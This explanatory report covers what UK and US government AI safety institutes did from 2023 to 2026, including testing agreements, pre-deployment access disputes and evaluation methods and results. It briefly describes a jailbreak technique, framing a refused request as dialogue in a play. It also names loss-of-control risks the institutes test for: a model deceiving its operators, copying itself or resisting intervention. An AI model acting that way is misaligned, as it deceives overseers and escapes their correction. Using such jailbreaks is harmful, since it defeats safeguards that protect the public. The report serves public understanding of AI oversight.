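# What government AI safety institutes delivered from 2023 to 2026

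## What are the AI safety institutes, and why were they created?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom opened the first on 2 November 2023, a day after the United States announced its own. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries that have since set up similar organisations, including France and Japan. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

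### From taskforce to institute

The British institute grew out of a temporary team. In April 2023, five months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces the taskforce's names from Foundation Model Taskforce to Frontier AI Taskforce to AI Safety Institute, and the body is now called the AI Security Institute. Its first progress report is dated 7 September 2023, when the team was eleven weeks old and had recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. By the end of October, the team had tripled its research capacity, and the leading AI companies had pledged to give it priority access to their models.

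On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent institute (technology secretary Donelan to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The announcement came ahead of an international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The summit's agenda was deliberately narrow, and officials left some other risks of AI to existing international processes and each country's domestic work (UK government, *AI Safety Summit introduction*).

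Shortly before the summit, the government published a discussion paper on the risks. The taskforce opened the summit with demonstrations of what AI systems could do. The Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI "poses significant risks", had 28 signatories by the UK AI Safety Institute's later count, including the United States, China and the European Union. The participants also agreed to support a report, chaired by Bengio, on the state of the science, with the new institute as its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024.

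The British government launched the institute on the summit's second day. Its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed Singapore, the United States and the AI company Google DeepMind among the partners. The institute took over the taskforce's research and testing. The science department kept two other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

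The Biden administration announced its plan for an American institute in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It assigned the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* connects the decision to President Biden's executive order on AI, signed earlier the same week, which gave the department new duties.

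### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the British case for an institute. Only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced AI systems, mostly inside the companies that built them, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Developers' safety research followed no common standard. Some tests also required secrets that only a state holds, because a tester has to know how to build a weapon to judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone build one.

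The government also saw barriers to sharing information. Competition law and intellectual property protections limit what rival companies can tell one another, and developers had no clear channel for informing the state. Ministers offered the institute as a trusted intermediary. They also had economic motives, as they expected safer AI to encourage businesses and public services to adopt it and wanted Britain to become a centre for AI safety research.

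In her 2023 foreword, Michelle Donelan compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. She conceded that only some of the risks were already causing harm and that the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". That disagreement helps to explain why the government chose to create a testing body, which could gather evidence on disputed dangers before Parliament had to decide what to do about them.

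### What the institutes could and could not do

The UK institute's official mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government gave it three functions: to test advanced systems, to carry out and support basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The tests were to cover

- skills that a malicious user could exploit, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons;
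- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination;
- the strength of a system's own protections;
- loss of control, meaning the possibility that a system might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

The US institute's assignment emphasized standards. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists standards for model safety and testing, methods for authenticating AI-generated content, the reduction of algorithmic discrimination, and privacy-preserving AI techniques. The institute was also meant to give researchers an environment for sharing information.

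Neither body could license a model, fine a developer or block a release. The British government wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe". The government also warned that tests might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities. The American institute inherited the role of NIST, which writes voluntary guidance for industry and does not enforce it. Three years later, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the British institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access depended on voluntary agreements.

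Because the UK institute had no regulatory powers, it needed no legislation and could open a week after Sunak announced it, with the cooperation of the companies it meant to test. This also meant that any change in a developer's conduct would depend on the developer's consent. The founding plan referred to "developing processes" for companies to respond when governments identified a risk, but it gave ministers no remedy if a company declined.

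### New names, altered missions

Both bodies have changed names since:

- April 2023: the British government announces its taskforce on advanced AI.
- 1 November 2023: the United States announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 2 November 2023: the British taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renames it the AI Security Institute.
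- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announces that the American institute will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Autumn 2026: the American body becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In Britain, the meaning of "security" had changed. The institute's founding paper of 2023 used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems against theft, damage and disruption, and included that work in the institute's scope. Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, used the word for dangers to the public from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The original plan already covered weapons and cyberattacks. The new part was a team on criminal misuse, which the government announced with the Home Office in *Tackling AI security risks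 to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

The renamed institute stopped focusing on bias but kept its concern with loss of control. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's assurance that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although biased outputs and discrimination had been among its first testing priorities. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, Kyle warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Security Institute still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended and how to oversee those that do not. It also lists research on AI's influence over people's views, which was part of the original social agenda.

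The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the research group AI Now Institute, was more critical. It described the UK institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science arm, as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, and warned that frontier models introduce security weaknesses of their own. The partnership supports the concern about military use, but the UK institute's published examples of its research are tests and protective measures, with no military applications.

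The American mission changed more. The 2023 summary included content authentication, algorithmic discrimination and privacy, but none of these is among the six tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick kept the voluntary standards, the voluntary agreements with developers and the testing for national security risks. He limited that testing to "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, without mentioning loss of control. The centre's new tasks were to assess adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, track international competition, and resist foreign regulation that it considered burdensome.

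Commentators disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the secretary promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop standards from limiting innovators. The two readings are compatible, because the testing function carried over but the administration gave it a different purpose.

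The 2026 change was almost entirely in wording. An executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) and required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). NASA was also revising its communications and digital systems to comply, according to Dinner (2026) in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The testing centre had its new name by 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks for the centre as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and without the earlier references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

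### The vocabulary of testing

Which systems count as *frontier models* changes as stronger ones appear. OpenAI's o1 was one in December 2024, but much stronger models have since displaced it. The British government acknowledged in 2023 that the term was contested, and it also let its institute examine narrower systems with a high potential for harm, which could include a program that designs toxic molecules.

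An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. For example, the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Such a score measures an ability, and neither institute has the authority to pass or fail a model on it.

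In *pre-deployment testing*, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it to the public. This gives the developer time to fix a problem before millions of people can exploit it. The UK and US institutes jointly tested o1 this way and published their report on 18 December 2024.

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse to give a recipe for a nerve agent. DualChem illustrates how hard it is to decide which requests a model should refuse. Its questions are about chemistry with both useful and harmful uses, and Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised both. Some of those answers may have been appropriate, since chemists ask such questions for good reasons. It is more troubling that the models' willingness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit.

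A *jailbreak* is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards. For example, a model that refuses a request for certain instructions might provide them if the user asks for them as dialogue in a play. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker does not need to find a new one for each request.

### Output, outcome and counterfactual

In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on their pre-deployment tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. The report is an *output*, something the institutes produced. In a hypothetical case where evaluators find a jailbreak during such a test and report it to the developer, whose engineers then fix it, the fix is an *outcome*, a change in the world that resulted from the work.

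If the developer's staff already had the same jailbreak on their list and would have closed it a week later, the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the institute, differs from what happened by one week. That week may matter a great deal if the release falls within it, but hardly at all if the release is months away.

Outputs are easier to count than outcomes or an institute's own contribution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, which is a substantial output. Measuring the outcome would require knowing how many of those flaws the developers fixed. To isolate the institute's contribution, one would also need to know how many the developers or other outside testers would have missed.

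A developer that expects government testers may search harder for flaws beforehand, so an institute can deserve some credit even for flaws that the company's staff find on their own. Judging by the founding argument about state secrets, government testers are probably hardest to replace in tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, which a company's engineers are unlikely to have.

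## What do the testing agreements allow, and who has signed them?

Government testers can apply their classified knowledge to an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Five companies have signed testing agreements with the US centre: OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026. The UK institute has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All of this access is voluntary, and the public descriptions of the agreements mention no power to delay a release.

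### The undertaking at Bletchley

The first promise of access came in June 2023, before either institute existed, when Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). On the second day of the Bletchley summit, he announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

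The document behind that announcement is much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, lists ten governments, the European Union and ten company names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China, which had joined the wider declaration on AI risks, is not listed. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", which applied more to the United States than to the UK, since most of the companies were American. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model in any form.

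Officials nonetheless described it as a deal. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) records that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that leading developers had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing "for the most extreme risks". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, used Sunak's word "landmark" in evidence to Parliament that winter. The companies may have given fuller assurances in private, but the published statement does not contain them, so a company that later withheld a model from testing would have violated the spirit of the Bletchley summit but no written term.

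### The access disputes of 2024

The UK institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. Large AI companies were already pressing the government to test faster, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Guardian. The institute acknowledged that it could not test every released model and would concentrate on the most advanced. It chose them by estimating their risk of harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they were likely to be.

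On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had seen the models developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), she said the institute was testing models before and after deployment, but declined to name them because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She expected developers to take "relevant action" on any risks testers found.

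Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to unreleased models. Clark's committee repeated the report in May with the caveat "if true". It asked the government to say which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, which changes developers had made or refused, and which companies, if any, had denied access. While preparing *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the promised models and received no answer.

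In the same month the institute published results for five models that were already public. That is consistent with Politico's account, but equally consistent with the institute testing unreleased models in confidence. By October the AI Security Institute reported that it had "conducted several pre-deployment tests". In November officials said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). That total presumably includes models that were already public, so it does not show how often the institute tested models before release.

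The government formally replied to the committee in January 2025, after a change of ruling party. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that ministers promised to give the institute a basis in law to strengthen its role in leading voluntary collaboration. They also said that many details of its work with developers were commercially sensitive and could not be published, and the MPs did not get the list they had asked for. Separately, a minister repeated the new government's manifesto commitment to "binding requirements" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

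### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each of OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

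The two governments had prepared for this in April by signing their own memorandum on developing tests together, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). Within four months of the company agreements, the institutes had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. According to Politico, both companies were among those that had not yet given the British testers early access that spring.

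The US centre announced a second round of agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce Department spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

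The stated purpose of the agreements had moved from safety to national security along with the centre's mission, but pre-release access survived the change.

The five signatories include most of the best-known American developers that took part in the Bletchley summit. Meta also took part but has not signed, and neither have Amazon or the French company Mistral AI.

### The British partnerships

Britain's arrangements are more varied and harder to compare. On 11 December 2025 the UK institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, extending an existing partnership. In February 2026 it added a partnership with ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, to study the security and social effects of voice systems. The Microsoft partnership followed on 5 May, the same day as the American announcement.

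Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes different work with each institute. With the US centre, Microsoft will develop shared data and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. With the UK institute, it will study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft says the agreements as a whole involve work "to test Microsoft's frontier models". The AI Security Institute's shorter *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the research but gives no terms for access to unreleased models.

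A company can offer a research partnership without model access, and vice versa. The clearest description of British access is in the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published in September 2025. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details" as well as the models themselves.

In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before deployment (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). In July he was more specific, saying that it receives recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The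 July statement is the safer guide to the institute's access, because "engaged" could mean a meeting.

### What the testers get

The American agreements cover models before and after release, but neither announcement sets a minimum testing period or defines release. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked the company to define deployment as when a model becomes publicly accessible (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)). Without such a definition, a company could offer a model to the public as an early version, show it to government testers afterwards, and still call the test pre-deployment.

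To measure what a model knows about nerve agents, testers need a version that doesn't refuse questions about them. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, which implies that they do not always do so. The UK institute gets similar access in at least some cases. In cyber tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which screen requests for help with hacking. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need them running and need to know how they work.

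*Testing after release.* A result from before launch can go out of date, because users find new jailbreaks and developers update their models. The American agreements therefore allow continued assessment after release. Testers need no agreement for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The two institutes could jointly assess one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 without needing its developer's cooperation.

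The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the US government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who specialise in AI and national security.

*Confidentiality.* In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The US centre reported more than 40 evaluations but did not name the models.

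Test results go to the developer as feedback and to government as intelligence. NIST describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements". The announcements include no requirement that a company fix the problems testers find, or that an institute tell the public if the company declines.

### What the agreements leave out

The largest omission is the power to delay a release. If testers found days before a launch that the model could help design a pathogen, under the published terms they could only warn the company and their own ministers. The announcements also contain no penalty for withholding a model and no right for the institute to choose which version it sees.

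This judgement rests on the announcements, which do not include the memoranda themselves. The full agreements may contain undisclosed notice periods or rules on who approves publication. A hidden veto is much less likely, because when the US government wanted to hold back models in June 2026, it acted outside the testing agreements.

That episode began on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which created a second voluntary arrangement. Under it, the government previews "covered models" before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government issued a directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, amid a disagreement about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access for all customers. The White House then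 asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). So a government can block access to a model without an agreement that provides for it, though few published rules govern how it does so.

The lack of rules drew complaints. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework supporting the order (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). They accepted that some portions may need to stay secret but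 argued that the government must disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Which models the institutes tested before release

The table lists selected major releases and the public evidence for each. "None listed" means the AI Security Institute's index of posts, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026, contains no evaluation of that model. Either government may still have tested the model confidentially.

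| Model | Developer | Year | Government tester before release | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 2024 | UK, by press report | Politico, relayed by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | 2024 | UK and US jointly | AI Security Institute, 19 November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2024 | UK and US jointly | AI Security Institute, 18 December 2024 |
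| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 2025 | None listed | OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" (Fortune) |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 2025 | None listed | Critics faulted Meta's brief safety disclosure (Fortune) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 2025 | None listed | Lawmakers' complaint (Fortune) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2025 | UK, on a pre-release snapshot | AI Security Institute, 26 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | 2025 | UK, according to an MP's question | Parallel Parliament, January 2026 |
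| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 2026 | UK, according to the minister | Parallel Parliament, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2026 | Probably UK | Published evaluation, plus the minister's general statement in July (eWEEK) |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | Covered only by the same general statement | The published cyber tests date from July, after its launch (eWEEK) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | UK tested it, but the index does not give the timing | AI Security Institute, 28 September 2026 |

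The confirmed cases come from three companies, and the evidence is thinner for Google DeepMind's models than for those of the other two. The table probably understates the American work most, since the US centre gave a total in May 2026 but no list. The GPT-4.1 row shows another gap in a voluntary system. OpenAI said it did not publish a safety report for the model because its own reasoning models were stronger. If agreements cover only "major new models" and the developer decides which models are major, it could use the same reasoning to keep a model from testers.

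### Would a law have won more access?

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed and depth. The UK institute began pre-deployment tests three months after it opened, while the binding requirements promised in January 2025 had not arrived nineteen months later. Companies have handed over things a cautious legislature might never have thought to require, including internal tools and models with their protections removed. A British law would also be hard to apply to an unreleased model on a server in California. Companies have their own reasons to take part, too. Microsoft, for example, acknowledges that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with.

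A legal minimum might even have reduced what the most willing companies shared, because lawyers tend to advise clients to do only what the law requires. This concern is reasonable, but the institute's officials did not seem to share it. In November 2024 they said the promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies.

Critics object to companies setting the terms of testing. Many evaluators who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, for its paper *Safety first?* said that current practice suits companies better than the public or regulators. According to the paper, developers prioritise tests of performance and of problems that could damage their reputations. It adds that testers who can observe a model's behaviour but cannot see its training data will struggle to tell whether it has unexpected abilities. The generous access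 of 2025 included safeguard details but does not resolve this problem, since neither government institute has announced access to training data.

*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) describes the companies' closer relations with testing bodies as part of an effort to hold off strict rules in both countries. If so, the tests would be no worse, but their success would weaken the case for a law that could cover companies that don't take part.

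By May 2026 even groups that welcomed government testing wanted companies to face stronger requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued that Anthropic's Mythos had made the "voluntary, developer-led oversight regime" inadequate. The Miami Herald reported that the group proposed requiring companies to pass a security review to qualify for government contracts. This would give testers leverage without a general licensing law, but only over companies that want federal contracts.

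The evidence so far suggests that voluntary agreements have worked well with companies that wanted to cooperate and poorly with the rest. A law would therefore probably help most with coverage and timing, by requiring every developer above some threshold to submit its models a fixed number of weeks before release. Deeper voluntary sharing could continue alongside it. The law would also have to specify what developers must submit, because an AI agent with internet access, passwords and permission to run code can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window.

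## How does the UK institute test a model, and what has it found?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a model by giving it tasks whose difficulty has been estimated, letting it use tools, repeating each task several times and counting the successes. In its first two years it tested more than 30 models and found rapid improvement in cyber skills, chemistry, biology and other fields. In 2026 it built harder tests, and models solved them sooner than it had forecast. By December, two OpenAI models could take control of a simulated company network, which the institute had expected no public model to do that year.

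### One cyber evaluation, step by step

In the AI Security Institute's first cyber tests, testers questioned a chatbot. The institute says that as models improved, its staff moved on to "capture-the-flag" tasks and then to whole simulated networks. In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a security weakness. A model that produces the text has shown that it found and used the weakness.

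The testers first sort the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. The lowest level in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst. An apprentice has one to three years of experience in cybersecurity, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten. These labels are approximate, since the report's summary puts apprentice-level work at less than a year. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Secrecy probably also keeps the answers out of developers' training data, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the tasks are sound.

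The second step is to set a human baseline. Experts estimate how long each cyber task would take a skilled person. The Trends Report uses these estimates rather than timed attempts, so any error in them carries over into the later calculations. The estimates are most uncertain for the hardest tasks, because those have the least human comparison data, according to CyberScoop.

The testers then give the model its tools. A program around the model, called a scaffold, lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. The testers also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In one set of experiments the limit was 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

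A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and token limit it is given. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute rewrote the instructions and improved the tools for one leading model, and its success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With this improved scaffold, the model needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate as it did with an unoptimised one. In the summer of 2026, the institute found that raising the token limit changed which tasks a model could solve and how fast the most capable models appeared to be improving. A score therefore describes a model together with its tools and token limit, and a determined attacker might do better with the same model.

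Each model normally attempts each task ten times, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A task's success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the model's score is its average success rate across all tasks.

Suppose a test had only four tasks, and a model given ten attempts at each solved them ten, eight, three and zero times. Its score would be the average of 100%, 80%, 30% and 0%, which is 52.5%. AISI measures the uncertainty in that score by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Here that is about 46 points divided by two, which gives a standard error of about 23 points. Adding tasks would reduce that error, but more attempts at the same four would barely change it.

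### From success rates to a doubling time

A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, so the institute tracks progress on a single scale by converting its results into a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. The method comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The institute plots a model's successes and failures against task length and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones and crosses 50% at the time horizon.

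The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' horizon to double:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

In the Trends Report, the cyber horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. If the exact figures were 5 minutes and 67 minutes, 30 months apart, the horizon would have grown 13.4 times, which is about 3.7 doublings, or one roughly every eight months. That matches the institute's published estimate of the doubling time, which it described as an upper bound.

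The result is sensitive to small errors in the first horizon. If that horizon were 10 minutes instead of 5, the doubling time in this example would be almost 11 months. Fitting a trend line through many models reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the weakest early models solved few tasks of any length.

The institute soon shortened its estimate of the doubling time. In November 2025, it had estimated eight months for both the 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of task that a model completes 50% and 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 calculation that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

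A horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. Part of the difference may come from the periods covered. The series in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, whereas the newer estimate starts when reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In May the AI Security Institute added that the latest models had exceeded even its previous trends. As CyberScoop noted, the institute based all these estimates on relatively few models, so one unusually strong release can shift them.

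At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a committee of MPs that AI systems might soon build their successors without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his comments to the institute's research on cyber horizons. Those horizons measure hacking rather than AI research, so they support his warning only indirectly.

### Cyber skills up to 2025

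The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they completed half, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could finish any expert-level task. In late 2023, models almost never completed ordinary software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time.

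Models still did poorly on longer attacks. In a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for safely testing attack skills, a model must carry out a sequence of actions without help. One of the institute's ranges had nine flags to find. Models increasingly found the easiest of the first three, but their success rates on the second and third stayed low. This was the main evidence in 2025 that good scores on isolated tasks did not yet mean a model could attack an organisation, but the institute's 2026 results overturned that conclusion.

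The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use". The institute adds that it may have underestimated what the models could do, because it often could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task) and did not always build a special scaffold.

### Chemistry and biology

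The chemistry and biology tests have a firmer human baseline than the cyber tests, because people with doctorates or similar experience answered the same questions as the models. Each test has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 models did about 40% worse than the experts in biology. Models first overtook the biology experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model did about 60% better than them, which implies a score of roughly 61%.

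Laboratory work takes more than knowing facts, so the institute also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two AI models graded each protocol on a ten-point scale, and a score below five meant the protocol lacked at least one essential component. The institute's staff checked a selection in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

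Models also helped people with no scientific background write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differed by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, about 54% of the model group would have done so.

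The institute then wrote questions about common problems in laboratory experiments and compared the models' advice with that of experts. A model first outperformed the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did so. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44% in biology. In mid-2025 models also overtook the experts on questions that included photographs, such as a picture of bacteria in a dish. This matters for misuse because a novice may not know how to describe a problem in words.

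The evidence about hands-on work is more limited. In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But more motivated participants may have used the model more, so this does not prove that the extra use helped.

In biological design, models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases when given only general instructions. But they struggled to assemble the pieces into a finished plasmid, a small circle of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering.

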